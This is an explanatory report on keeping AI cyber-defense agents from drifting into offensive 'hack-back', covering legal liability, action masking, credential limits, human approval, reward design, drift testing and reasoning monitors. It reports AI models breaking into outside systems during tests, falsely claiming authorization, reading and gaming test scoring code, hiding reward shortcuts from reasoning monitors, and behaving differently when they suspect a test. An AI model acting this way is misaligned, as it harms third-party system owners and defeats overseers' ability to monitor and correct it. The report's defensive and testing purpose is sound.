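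Cooper and Chertoff warn that a company in the federal program could face substantial liability if its agent bypasses its limits or human oversight, because the agent is then, by definition, acting outside government supervision. Under the international rules, however, the United States may still be responsible if it effectively controlled the operation, even if the agent ignored an instruction. France could then hold the United States responsible for an act that it had not authorized and for which the company had no immunity. Neither justification would help, because France had done nothing wrong and one company's design files are not an essential national interest.

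Congress is arguing about whether existing law is adequate. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reported on December 2 that House Democrats want to investigate AI companies and write new rules after models hacked outside systems during tests. Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing the laws it had. Stricter enforcement would reach companies that order or knowingly allow a break-in, but would do less about the third row, where there is no intent for prosecutors to prove.

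### Approval at machine speed

A defense agent can lawfully act inside its own network as fast as its operator allows. For actions outside it, the memorandum requires two directors to review each proposal after officials have checked the target and consulted other agencies. If approval took one day, an intruder moving at the 29-minute average cited earlier would have time for about 50 moves from one machine to the next. Even a ten-minute approval would take 22 times as long as the fastest recorded move, which took 27 seconds, so the program cannot authorize a response to an intrusion moving this fast.

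The memorandum could still authorize fast action in a planned campaign, because the directors approve an operation, which may contain many commands. If they approved disabling 40 named servers, an agent could disable all 40 within a minute without exceeding its written authority. The memorandum does not mention AI agents, but it directs the center to use automation where appropriate.

Criminals can rent new servers in minutes, so a list of targets may be out of date before the directors sign it. The directors could instead approve action against "any server the group uses," but the agent would then decide which servers those were, and therefore whose machines to disrupt, which is the decision the approval process exists to control.

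An agent's speed also makes the duty to stop less effective, because that duty begins only when the company discovers that an operation has gone too far. If an agent issues a command every two seconds and a person checks its log every ten minutes, the agent can issue 300 commands between checks. If the first one deleted the wrong customer's files, stopping at the next check would not restore them. Software that compares each command with a list of approved targets before the command runs could prevent some of these errors, provided the list is correct.

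## Limiting what a defense agent can do

Software that checks each command against an approved list works whatever the agent has decided. Other limits try to change what the agent decides, and these are generally weaker because the unwanted action remains available. The table runs roughly from the strongest limit to the weakest:

| Limit | What it does | How an unwanted action can still happen |
|---|---|---|
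| Removing actions | Takes the action off the agent's list | Another action has the same effect |
| Restricting credentials and connections | Keeps the action from reaching its target | The agent finds another password or route |
| Human approval | Holds the action until a person agrees | A person approves it by mistake, or the rule omits it |
| Shaping the reward | Makes the action score badly in training | The action still pays, or the agent learned too little |
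| Adjusting the policy at run time | Lowers the action's probability | Chance, given enough steps |
| Instructions | Tells the model not to do it | The model misreads, forgets or disregards them |

### Removing an action

If an agent chooses from a closed list, developers can delete an entry or mask it. A mask sets an action's probability to zero just before the agent chooses, and scales up the others to compensate:

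new π(a | o) = π(a | o) / (1 − m)

Here m is the total probability of the masked actions. If hack-back had a probability of 0.02 and restoring a server had a probability of 0.49, masking hack-back would raise the probability of restoring the server to 0.49/0.98, or 0.50. Hicks and colleagues recommend masking impossible moves because it helps agents learn efficiently. They also want simulators in which researchers can easily add and remove constraints, which would make it simple to test a defender with and without a given action.

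Masking an action takes almost no time, but masking a useful one reduces protection. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained defenders in the Yawning Titan simulator with and without the ability to place decoys. In one setup, the defender moved first on a network of ten machines, and the attacker struck in 90 percent of steps and never failed. Without decoys, even the best agents averaged 0.9 compromised machines at the worst point of each step. With decoys, all 25 agents trained on a simple reward kept the attacker out completely. An operator who banned decoys for being deceptive would have given up that protection.

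Nobody has measured what a defender loses by giving up hack-back, since none of the experiments described so far offered it that action.

Removing harmful actions from an agent's options fails when a permitted action can do the same harm. For example, an agent with outdated records may "restore" a machine that now belongs to someone else. Developers therefore have to limit both which actions an agent can take and which targets it can take them on.

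### When the agent has a command line

A language-model agent with a general command line has no short list of actions to edit, unlike the CAGE defender, which had 178. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments can write 10⁵⁰ different sequences of ten fragments. Most are meaningless, but nobody could review the rest one by one.

Hacking back doesn't require a separate command. A defense agent can use the same remote-login command to repair its company's own server or enter a stranger's, changing only the address. Banning specific commands offers little protection, because the agent can write a short program that does the same thing.

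Developers can replace the agent's command line with a small set of tools, such as "isolate," "restore" and "revoke credential." The software that runs the tools accepts only machines and accounts in the company's inventory as targets. With five tools and 1,000 machines, for example, the agent has a fixed set of 5,000 possible actions.

*Ask the Expert* (2026) describes a similar interface. A language model guides a reinforcement-learning defender during training. The defender uses the simulator's full action set, but the model can refer only to a small set of repairs on individual machines. The researchers set this limit to keep the language interface simple, not to prevent offensive behavior, but the design shows that a model can contribute its knowledge without a command line.

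The tools cannot carry out a repair that nobody anticipated. An operator could let the agent use a command line only to examine copies of suspicious files in a sealed environment, and have it refer unusual repairs on the live network to a person.

### Restricting credentials and outbound connections

Operators can also limit what an agent can reach. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on this in August 2026, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes the recommended controls. The agent gets its own identity and only the permissions its task requires. Its credentials expire as soon as practicable. The network allows only connections on an approved list. A separate program, called a proxy, can add a password to the agent's request, so the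 agent never sees the password and cannot reuse it elsewhere.

Blocking outbound connections is the most direct barrier to hack-back. If the agent decides to enter an attacker's server, the connection fails.

Defense agents are harder to confine than most other agents because they often have administrator rights over machines with their own internet access. An agent blocked from connecting to an outside server might order one of those machines to connect instead. The block therefore has to cover every machine the agent controls, and the agent must not be able to change the firewall that enforces it.

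*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), which Australia's cyber security centre wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, advises operators to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges and to deny them write access to logs. In its example, a patching agent has broad rights to change files. An insider who does not work in the IT department asks the agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion even if the agent did not recognize that the request was improper.

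These restrictions add little delay to each action, but they can cut the agent off from outside information about new threats. The strictest of the NCSC's four levels allows no external network access and requires a model that runs on the operator's own computers, which excludes models available only from their developers' servers.

Configuration errors are a common cause of failure, and one left internet access open in Anthropic's tests. Approved lists go out of date, and some systems check an agent's permissions only at startup, so the agent keeps its access after the operator withdraws it. Tight control over the credentials an agent receives doesn't stop it from using passwords it finds in files. The NCSC warns that agents may discover and exploit weaknesses in the controls themselves, and recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks that each one works.

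### Requiring human approval

Under an approval rule, the agent can act freely except on listed actions, which need a person's approval first. The NCSC distinguishes this from having a person watch and intervene, and from having no human review. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes the NCSC's framework for judging the risk of automating an action, which considers the action's reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Isolating the server that checks everyone's identity affects the whole company, so it belongs on the list, whereas isolating one office computer affects one person and is easy to undo. If the agent can send commands to outside machines, those commands belong on the list too.

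The delay depends on how many actions are on the list. Suppose one reviewer takes an average of two minutes per request and can therefore handle 30 an hour. In the simplest model of a queue, where requests arrive at random and review times vary, the average time from request to decision is:

W = 1 / (30 − λ) hours

Here λ is the number of requests per hour. At 10 requests an hour, a decision takes 3 minutes. At 20 it takes 6 minutes, and at 28 it takes 30 minutes, about as long as an average attacker needs to reach a second machine. A list that covers too much can delay urgent requests along with trivial ones.

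Approval can fail even when the reviewer responds quickly. If a request describes a supplier's server as a company backup machine, the reviewer may believe it, so software should independently look up who owns the server and add that information to the request. The agent may also reach the same result through an action that isn't on the list of those needing approval, as GPT-4o mini did when it shared a customer list through a tool the rules did not cover.

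ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. But an intruder keeps working while a defense agent is stopped, so operators must also decide what the agent should do if nobody answers.

Some evidence suggests that human review should rank higher. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* describes an incident at Britain's AI Security Institute in which test agents had unrestricted internet access. According to this summary, the institute reported that human review and good security practice were critical to limiting the damage, and that human vigilance matters more than technical barriers when agents are more capable. One incident can't settle the ranking, but people can notice problems that no rule covers.

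### Shaping the reward

A reinforcement-learning agent can learn to avoid an action if the action lowers its score. The penalty adds no delay once the agent is running, but designers have to decide how many points to subtract for each kind of harm. Bates and colleagues found that such choices are often arbitrary. Yawning Titan's standard reward, for example, subtracts 10 points for isolating a machine and 1 for restoring one, with no clear justification for either number.

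The researchers tested the effect of this by comparing detailed rewards like these with sparse ones, which respond to only one or two outcomes. They trained 25 agents on each reward and tested each agent in 1,000 games. The table shows average results for agents from a faster version of CAGE Challenge 2, in games of 100 steps. The sparse reward gave a point only when no machine was compromised and the attacker was still confined to the part of the network with the office computers.

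| Average per game | Sparse reward | Standard reward |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's privileged access, office computers | 20.64 | 4.20 |
| Attacker's privileged access, business servers | 1.31 | 21.80 |
| Attacker's privileged access, operational server | 0.33 | 8.12 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Machines restored | 66.33 | 85.58 |

Agents trained on the standard reward restored machines more often than those trained on the sparse reward, even though only the standard reward subtracts a point for each restore. Bates and colleagues suggest that the standard-reward agents rarely restored office computers because a restore loses as many points as leaving an office computer compromised for ten steps. The attacker could then move on to the business servers, where these agents made about two-thirds of their restores.

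The paper concludes that sparse rewards produce less risky policies, but its results are mixed. In Yawning Titan, the worst 5 percent of results averaged 2.87 compromised machines with the sparse reward and 6.52 with a detailed one. In the CAGE version, the sparse reward did worse by this measure, averaging 3.11 machines compared with 2.02 for the detailed reward. Agents trained with the sparse reward usually confined the attacker more effectively, but they let it disrupt the operational server more often.

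In this study, "risk" means losing machines to the attacker, not overreach by the defender. No agent could act outside its own network. A sparse reward would not discourage hack-back by itself, because an agent that kept its network clean by breaking into the attacker's computer would earn the same point per step as it would for a lawful defense.

A penalty deters an agent from hack-back only if it exceeds the losses that hack-back would prevent. In the earlier example from CAGE Challenge 2, the defender lost 11.2 points per step to an attack in its final stage. If no action with a smaller penalty would end the attack, a 10-point penalty would not deter hack-back, even if it prevented only one step of losses. With 100 steps left and no discount for later rewards, the penalty would have to exceed 1,120 points. Designers can set a very large penalty, but to make it large enough they have to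 anticipate the worst attack the agent will face.

An agent may also learn little from penalties for rare events. Agents that lost a point only when the attacker achieved its final goal performed worst in both simulators, partly because the penalty became rarer as they improved.

### Adjusting the policy at run time

Retraining an agent whenever its operator's priorities change is slow. In October 2026 Mujtaba and colleagues, who work at the software company Kitware, published a method that leaves the trained agent alone and adjusts its choices as it runs. It mixes two policies:

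π(a | o) = (1 − α) π_RL(a | o) + α π_align(a | o)

π_RL is the policy learned from reward. π_align, the alignment policy, gives higher probabilities to actions that serve a goal the operator has chosen. The weight α runs from 0, which leaves the trained agent unchanged, to 1, which puts the alignment policy in full control.

The goals were confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (preventing unauthorized changes) and availability (keeping services working for legitimate users). The researchers added database, web and login servers to CAGE Challenge 2 and left them out of the reward, so the agent was not trained to protect them. The alignment policy scored every available action by how much it would protect the servers relevant to the chosen goal.

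They also tried an adaptive version that sets α to 1 when it detects damage to a relevant server and to 0 otherwise. For comparison, they trained other agents with a reward bonus for serving the goal. The table shows results for confidentiality on the smallest network, which had 16 machines:

| Defender | Steps with an action that served the goal | Reward for the rest of the network | Damage score for the added servers |
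|---|---|---|---|
| Only monitors | 0% | −3,199 | 0.61 |
| Trained policy alone | 0% | −588 | 0.61 |
| Mixed, α = 0.5 | 53% | −991 | 0.29 |
| Alignment policy alone, α = 1 | 100% | −3,648 | 0.27 |
| Adaptive | 52% | −970 | 0.28 |
| Trained with a large bonus | 90% | −723 | 0.27 |

The equal mixture cut the damage by about half and kept most of the defense on the rest of the network. Giving the alignment policy full control barely reduced the damage further, and it scored worse there than a defender that only monitored the network. The adaptive version did slightly better than the equal mixture, but it responds one step late because it has to detect damage first.

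The percentages in the second column are less informative than they look, because an alignment policy that makes half of the choices and always picks a suitable action will pick one in about half of all steps.

Training with a bonus gave the best balance on this network, but run-time mixing worked better on large ones. When the goal was availability, agents trained with a large bonus chose suitable actions in 89 percent of steps on a network of 16 machines, 87 percent on 31 and only 6 percent on 46. The researchers suspect that the bonus became too rare to learn from. The percentages for run-time mixing were nearly the same on all four networks, the largest of which had 61 machines.

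Those percentages stayed stable while performance on the rest of the network got worse. On 46 machines, the equal mixture for availability cut damage to the added servers from 0.59 to 0.14. But its reward for the rest of the network was −11,627, compared with −2,102 for the trained policy alone and −8,343 for a defender that only monitored. An operator would have to check both measures before relying on a mixture.

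Mujtaba and colleagues did not test the method on hack-back, and no action in their experiments reached outside the defender's own network.

### Discouraging and forbidding

A preference may be enough for goals like availability, where one poor choice rarely matters. It is much less suitable for an action that must never happen. Suppose an unwanted action has a probability of 0.02 per step under the trained policy and zero under the alignment policy, and the alignment policy gets 90 percent of the weight. The mixed probability is:

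0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.002

If that probability stays the same at every step, the chance that the action occurs at least once in 200 steps is:

1 − (1 − 0.002)²⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

| Weight on the alignment policy | Probability per step | Chance of at least one in 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 98% |
| 50% | 0.01 | 87% |
| 90% | 0.002 | 33% |
| 99% | 0.0002 | 4% |
| Any weight, with the action removed | 0 | 0% |

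Cutting the per-step probability to a tenth mostly delays the action. After 2,000 steps, the chance that the agent has taken it at least once is back to 98 percent. An agent on a real network has no final step, so any fixed probability above zero eventually makes the action almost certain.

The example also understates the risk, because Kitware's alignment policy gives every available action some probability, however small. If it gave the unwanted action a probability of 0.001, the mixed probability would be 0.0029, and the chance of the action occurring at least once in 200 steps would rise to about 44 percent. The adaptive version would be riskier still, because it runs the trained policy unchanged whenever it detects no damage. If it detected no damage in half of the 200 steps, the chance would be at least 87 percent.

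Mixing and removal can work together. An operator could mask hack-back and then use α to set priorities among the actions that remain.

### Instructing the model

Instructions are the easiest limit to set for a language-model agent, and they add almost no delay. Operators can list the systems the agent may touch, the actions it must never take and when it should ask for help. Instructions can also cover situations that the designers of a tool or firewall rule did not foresee, if the model applies them sensibly.

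Written instructions work only if the model follows them. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder of the task's scope had much less effect on Mythos 5 when it came a few turns before the harmful step. On long tasks, a prohibition may also disappear when software condenses the agent's history to fit the model's memory. The NCSC therefore suggests repeating critical instructions, but it also advises "do not rely on prompting alone."

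Poor instructions can also do harm. In its experiments, Irregular demanded that agents overcome every obstacle, which probably contributed to the break-ins. An operator who writes "stop the attacker at any cost" weakens the other instructions in the same prompt.

### Why defenders cannot use agents as attackers do

In September 2026, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers do. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* opens with security researcher Halvar Flake's observation that attackers face technical problems while defenders face political ones.

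An attacker's agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds, but a defense agent often doesn't, because a quiet network may be secure or may contain an undetected intruder. This makes it hard to give a defense agent the right goal. For example, guidance from ASD's ACSC describes an agent that has to maximize a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts.

An attacker whose exploit fails can usually try again, but a defender works on live systems, where a bad patch can cut off remote access for a whole company. In Martin's summary of the argument, a person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. In *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, Heaton (2026) repeats some of the NCSC's examples of obstacles that no agent can remove, such as needing money to replace an old server or permission to change a firewall when nobody knows what the change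 might break.

Chismon recommends starting with low-risk work, such as summarizing threat reports for analysts. He says the problem of making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy is still unsolved, and that organizations should meanwhile keep improving their security by traditional means.

### Are limited defenders too slow?

One objection to having a person weigh each action is that an intruder can move between machines in minutes or seconds, too fast for a person to keep up. Experiments by Bates and colleagues in the Yawning Titan simulator show how much timing can matter. Agents trained on the best sparse reward had an average of 0.9 machines compromised when the attacker always moved first and the defender always replied. The average rose to 4.5 when the attacker sometimes moved twice before the defender could respond.

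The British government takes the objection seriously. Computer Weekly reports that GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, has drawn up plans for "machine-speed cyber defence," in which red and blue agents would find weaknesses and defend against them, possibly without human intervention. The system, called Cyber Shield, is meant to protect government networks and critical infrastructure.

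But most of the limits described here do not slow an agent down. A closed list of tools and a blocked outbound connection take effect almost instantly. Only human approval adds a substantial delay, so the useful question is which actions need it. Let p be the probability that an alert is genuine, D the extra damage if the agent waits during a real attack, and C the cost of acting on a false alarm. On cost alone, acting immediately is better when:

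pD > (1 − p)C

Suppose 30 percent of alerts are genuine. If waiting to isolate an office computer would add $20,000 of damage during a real attack, and a needless isolation costs $500, the expected loss is $6,000 from waiting (30 percent of $20,000) and $350 from isolating (70 percent of $500), so the agent should act at once. For the company's identity server, waiting might add $100,000 of damage and a needless isolation might cost $300,000. The expected loss is then $30,000 from waiting and $210,000 from isolating, so the agent should ask a person first. Operators can reduce the cost of a needless action by making it temporary, for example by reconnecting an isolated computer after 30 minutes unless a person confirms the decision.

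This calculation cannot justify hack-back, because a mistake would harm an outside owner who never agreed to that risk. A defender also does not usually need hack-back to act quickly. Blocking a hostile server at the company's own boundary is at least as fast as breaking into it, and works even if the server belongs to another victim.

Companies can also reduce the need for speed by fixing weaknesses before an attack. Replacing an exposed password in advance, for example, stops an attacker from using it, however fast the attacker is. According to Martin, in most of the 2026 incidents in which AI models reached real systems during tests, the models got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. The NCSC's November post on attacks by AI agents is titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*.

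The objection is strongest when the only fast response would badly disrupt the company. If an attack arrives through the supplier that runs the company's payroll, blocking the supplier may stop the intruder but also keep employees from being paid. The company can decide beforehand whether its agent may block the supplier without asking, but either choice could harm the company.

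## Testing and monitoring for drift

Any of these limits can fail, and an agent that stayed within them last month may behave differently after retraining or a change of model. Operators therefore need to check whether an agent has moved toward offensive behavior before they deploy it and while it runs.

### Comparing versions of an agent

The definition of drift translates fairly directly into a measurement. A tester runs the old and new versions of an agent through the same incidents many times. The tester then labels each action by whose machine it touched, whether the owner had authorized it, and what it did there. The labels should come from the test network's own records, because an agent that mistakes a supplier's server for a company backup will also describe it wrongly. A run counts as a violation if it contains at least one offensive action. Counting runs works better than counting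 actions, since one break-in may take hundreds of commands. Then:

drift = violation rate of new version − violation rate of old version

The tester should also compare each version's behavior with its written mandate. If both versions enter outside machines in 5 percent of runs, the formula gives zero even if the mandate forbids entering them.

Anthropic made a comparison of this kind after its 2026 testing incidents. It placed nine models at the same decision points from the incident records and counted how often each held back on its next turn. At the point where Claude Mythos 5 had committed to publishing its malicious package, Mythos 5 held back about 23 percent of the time, its successor Mythos 5.1 about 85 percent and Claude Opus 5 every time. At the decision point from the internal research model's run, however, Opus 5 almost never held back, while the older Opus 4.6 did so about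 85 percent of the time. Testing with only one of these incidents would have led to the wrong conclusion about Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges a weakness in the method, which is that each model was continuing another model's actions, and only for one turn.

In reinforcement learning, chance affects training as well as testing. Hicks and colleagues recommend training several times with different random seeds and reporting confidence intervals. If five training runs of the same design produce violation rates between 0 and 4 percent, a difference of two percentage points between versions may be due to chance.

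### A test that could find hack-back

A test can detect hack-back only if the agent is able to hack back. The defenders that Potteiger and colleagues retrained are successive versions of one agent, as a drift test requires, but none of their actions could reach outside their own network. Even an aggressive agent would score zero violations there, so the score would not show whether an agent was restrained.

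The sealed network proposed earlier, in which the defender's logs contain a password for a supplier's server, could serve as a drift test with some additions. It would also need a server the attacker rents and a bystander's computer with no part in the attack, both within reach of the agent's ordinary tools. Testers would then vary the intensity of the attack:

| Condition | What the agent faces |
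|---|---|
| Control | No attacker, but ordinary faults such as failed logins and a crashed service |
| Low | One slow intruder who leaves after removal |
| Medium | One fast intruder who returns after each removal |
| High | Several intruders at once, some of whom disable the agent's tools |

If the agent enters outside machines as often in the control as under attack, it has a general tendency to overreach. If it never does so in the control but does so more often as the attack intensifies, it is reacting to the attacker.

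Details of the test setting can distort the result. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, rebuilt the main steps of the Hugging Face break-in in simplified form and tested publicly available models on them. They warn that a sparse environment may raise the rate of misbehavior because agents concentrate on the few available options. They also found that adding one sentence telling agents they had been trained to collaborate greatly increased how often the agents asked each other for help. A drift test should therefore include plenty of ordinary machines and use the agent's exact deployment prompt.

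The tester also has to protect the scoring. In one of the rebuilt steps, some agents broke into the service that hosted the test, read the scoring code and changed their behavior to suit it. They mistakenly concluded that asking other agents for help, which was the misbehavior under study, would earn points. Slocum and colleagues excluded those runs.

### What 300 clean runs can show

Suppose an agent completes 300 runs without a violation. If its true violation rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95 percent confidence:

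p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If an agent commits no violations in n test runs, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its violation rate is roughly 3/n. An agent with a perfect record over 300 runs could therefore still commit a violation in 1 percent of incidents. At a large operator where the agent handles 1,000 incidents a day, that could mean ten violations a day.

| Runs without a violation | Highest plausible rate | Violations at 1,000 incidents a day |
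|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.6% | 46 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every ten days |
| 1.1 million | 0.0003% | 1 a year |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. But they apply only to incidents like those in the test, and repeated runs of a few scenarios reveal less than the same number of runs spread across varied scenarios. Slocum and colleagues ran each of their scenarios 64 times per model, which was enough to find common behaviors but could easily miss one that occurs in 1 percent of runs.

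Comparing two versions takes even more runs. If the old version has no violations in 300 runs and the new one has three, also in 300 runs, the difference may be luck. If both versions had the same underlying violation rate, all three violations would come from the new version about one time in eight. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the violation rate from 1 to 2 percent, a tester needs about 2,300 runs of each version. Tracking warning signs that are more common than violations can help. If an agent goes from probing outside machines in 4 percent of runs to 12 percent, its behavior has measurably changed, even if it has hardly ever broken into one.

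Testers can also search for violations instead of waiting for them. Slocum and colleagues had one AI agent invent scenarios to provoke another, starting from only a general description of the behavior. The search eventually reproduced all four steps of the break-in. For the rarest step, using a reviewer that learned from each batch of attempts cut the computing needed for an 80 percent chance of success by a factor of 2.2. Such a search can show that an agent is capable of a violation under some conditions, but the resulting rate is a poor guide to how often violations occur in ordinary use, because the scenarios were chosen to provoke them. People still have to name the behavior to look for, and Slocum and colleagues found that standard tests did not cover most of the behaviors in the Hugging Face case.

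### Detecting unfamiliar situations

No test covers every incident, so a deployed agent also needs a way to recognize when it is outside its experience. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos built a detector for this purpose and tested it in CAGE Challenge 2. They recorded 10,000 games of 100 steps against each of two scripted attackers, one that takes over each part of the network in turn and one that goes straight for the operational server. For every step, the detector stored the state of the network, the defender's action and the state that followed. In later games, it raised an alarm when a combination of these was missing from its records or had a probability below a chosen threshold.

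The researchers then ran 1,000 new games against each of the same attackers. Since both attackers were familiar, the alarms in these games were essentially false:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Games with an alarm, thorough attacker | Games with an alarm, direct attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The combination never occurred in training | 15 | 1 |
| Its probability was below 0.00001 | 1,000 | 782 |

The stricter rule flags nearly every game, so it is useless. If each incident resembled a game, an operator handling 1,000 incidents a day would get between one and 15 false alarms a day with the first rule.

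When the attacker switched from the thorough strategy to the direct one, the detector raised an alarm at the next step. The defender then restored the affected machine and switched to the policy trained for the new attacker, after which each game had at most two unfamiliar steps. The alarms continued if the defender switched policies without restoring the machine, or if the detector and defender had no experience of the new attacker.

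These results come only from the simulator, where four bits describe each machine's condition. A real network has far more possible states, so a detector that flags every new combination would probably raise many more false alarms. The automatic restore would also be riskier there because of the problems with outdated records discussed earlier. More broadly, the researchers aim to pass unfamiliar situations to human experts, which is safer when the agent may not know whose machine it is about to wipe.

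An unfamiliar situation is not the same as offensive conduct. The detector's records contain nothing about ownership or permission, so all four combinations are possible:

| | Authorized action | Offensive action |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar situation** | Isolating a machine during a known attack | Disabling an outside server, as the agent often did in training |
| **Unfamiliar situation** | Isolating a machine during a new kind of attack | Entering an outside server for the first time |

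The detector would miss an offensive action that already appears in its records of normal behavior. It could also miss gradual drift if its operators rebuilt those records after each retraining, because each new version's behavior would become the standard for normal. It is more useful as a warning that the agent's past test results may no longer apply.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Language-model agents often write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor may spot a plan to enter an outside machine before the agent carries it out. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that a second model reading this reasoning could catch cheating on programming tasks far more effectively than one that saw only actions and outputs. The monitor could be weaker than the model it watched.

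However, the reasoning may omit what matters. In one of Slocum and colleagues' scenarios, the model GLM 5.2 tried to break through a server's restrictions in all 64 runs but expressed reservations about hacking in only two. It raised concerns about making up data in 47 runs. A monitor that relied on the model to express reservations about hacking would have missed nearly all the attempts.

A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested monitors on its incident records, those that read the model's reasoning caught every incident except the one involving Mythos 5. In that incident, the model's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody would be harmed. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behavior reliably.

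Asking the agent direct questions may reveal more, but the answers depend on the wording. When Anthropic paused Claude Opus 4.7 during its attack on a real company and asked whether it had authorization, the model said yes 75 percent of the time. When asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's system, the model admitted every time that it did not. A monitor for a defense agent could ask these more specific questions before any action on an outside machine and check the answers against the agent's mandate.

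### What happens when training penalizes the reasoning

Developers may be tempted to train an agent to stop mentioning attacks in its reasoning, which is dangerous, as Google showed in a small training run separate from its production models. The run put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning, and Google estimated how this affected the model's use of shortcuts that earn reward without properly doing the task.

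Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The model's open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61 percent, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the pressure on its reasoning probably caused it to mention them less.

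If the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start of training and the 26 percent rise reflects their true number, it would have taken 1,260 at the end. The number taken silently would have risen from 112 to about 459, yet a monitor that counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement.

The run involved shortcuts on training tasks, not attacks, but penalizing an agent for writing about attacks could plausibly have the same effect. The agent might stop writing that it plans to enter a supplier's server and enter it anyway. The penalty would also discourage legitimate work, because a defender has to reason about exploits and stolen passwords to understand an intruder. Developers would do better to penalize entering the server, using the test network's records to detect it, and to keep the reasoning monitor's output out of the reward.

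Even a penalty on acts depends on catching them. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyzes training in which an agent earns reward for a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. If a violation gains g points, the monitor detects it with probability q and the penalty is F, breaking the rule pays whenever:

g > qF

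In the earlier CAGE example, hack-back could save the defender 1,120 points over 100 steps. If the monitor caught one violation in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 11,200 points instead of 1,120. Baum adds that further training can make the agent better at evading the monitor, which lowers q and raises the necessary penalty further. This is an analysis of incentives, not an experiment, but it fits what happened in Google's run.

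Once a model has learned to hide misbehavior from a monitor of its reasoning, restoring honest reasoning is difficult. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), researchers trained a small model to cheat on programming tests while evading such a monitor, until the monitor caught only 1.4 percent of the cheating. One repair method raised this to 54.5 percent, but the monitor then wrongly flagged 20.1 percent of legitimate solutions. At those rates, an operator with ten violations among 1,000 daily incidents would catch five or six and get about 199 false alarms.

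### When an agent suspects a test

An agent that believes it is in a simulation may behave differently from one that believes the network is real. OpenAI reports that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced alignment test results. The direction of the effect varies. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots and found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous runs where its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, compared with 39 percent of the other hazardous runs. If a defense agent behaved the same way, tests would underestimate how often it hacks back.

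Suspecting a test can also fail to make an agent safer, or can make it less safe. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) found that Grok 4.7 called its surroundings a simulation in 54 of 72 runs, compared with 6 of 84 for Grok 4.6. Recognizing this did not by itself make the model safer. In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, some agents decided they were in a test of capability or creative problem-solving, and at least one took this as a reason to try hacks outside its assignment. An agent that thinks its safety is being tested has an incentive to stay within its assignment, so what an agent believes the test is for may matter more than whether it suspects one.

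Testers can run the same incident with stronger and weaker signs that the network is real. If the agent's violation rate changes, they should not assume that the laboratory rate applies in deployment. They can also connect a new version of the agent to live alerts and record its commands without running them. The setting is then real, but the agent never sees the results of its actions, so this method is better for judging its first response than for judging how it handles a long contest with an intruder.

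### Records from deployed agents

Deployment provides a much larger sample than any test, if operators keep adequate records. After 30 days without a violation at 1,000 incidents a day, the highest plausible violation rate falls to 0.01 percent. That assumes the records show every violation, and if they show only half, the rate doubles to 0.02 percent.

Anthropic's search for its own incidents shows how easily violations can escape notice. An AI-assisted search of its records first produced about 141,000 transcripts for review, but missed a group that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This review found no further cases of similar severity. A defense agent's operator could start with an equally simple filter that flags every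 command whose target is not in the company's inventory.

The records for each incident would need to include:

- the versions of the model, prompt, tools and stored memory, so that testers can repeat the incident;
- every command in the form in which it ran, with its target, the credential it used and its result;
- who owned the target at that moment, according to a source the agent cannot edit;
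- the mandate in force and any human approval;
- the agent's reasoning, stored unedited and kept out of training rewards.

The agent should not be able to alter these records, and network equipment should keep a separate log of outgoing connections. Operators also need to record the attempts that their controls block. If a firewall keeps an agent out of outside servers, the agent's conduct looks unchanged, but if blocked attempts rise from two to 50 a month, the agent may have become more inclined to break in.

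When an agent crosses a boundary, the incident report should identify the first action outside its authorized scope, the machines it affected, and whether the operator has told their owners. It should also include how many incidents the agent handled over the same period, since three violations in 500 incidents call for a different response than three in 500,000. The operator should replay the incident without any text the attacker planted, to check for hijacking, and replay it again with the previous version of the agent. If the previous version crosses the same boundary, the latest update probably isn't the cause.
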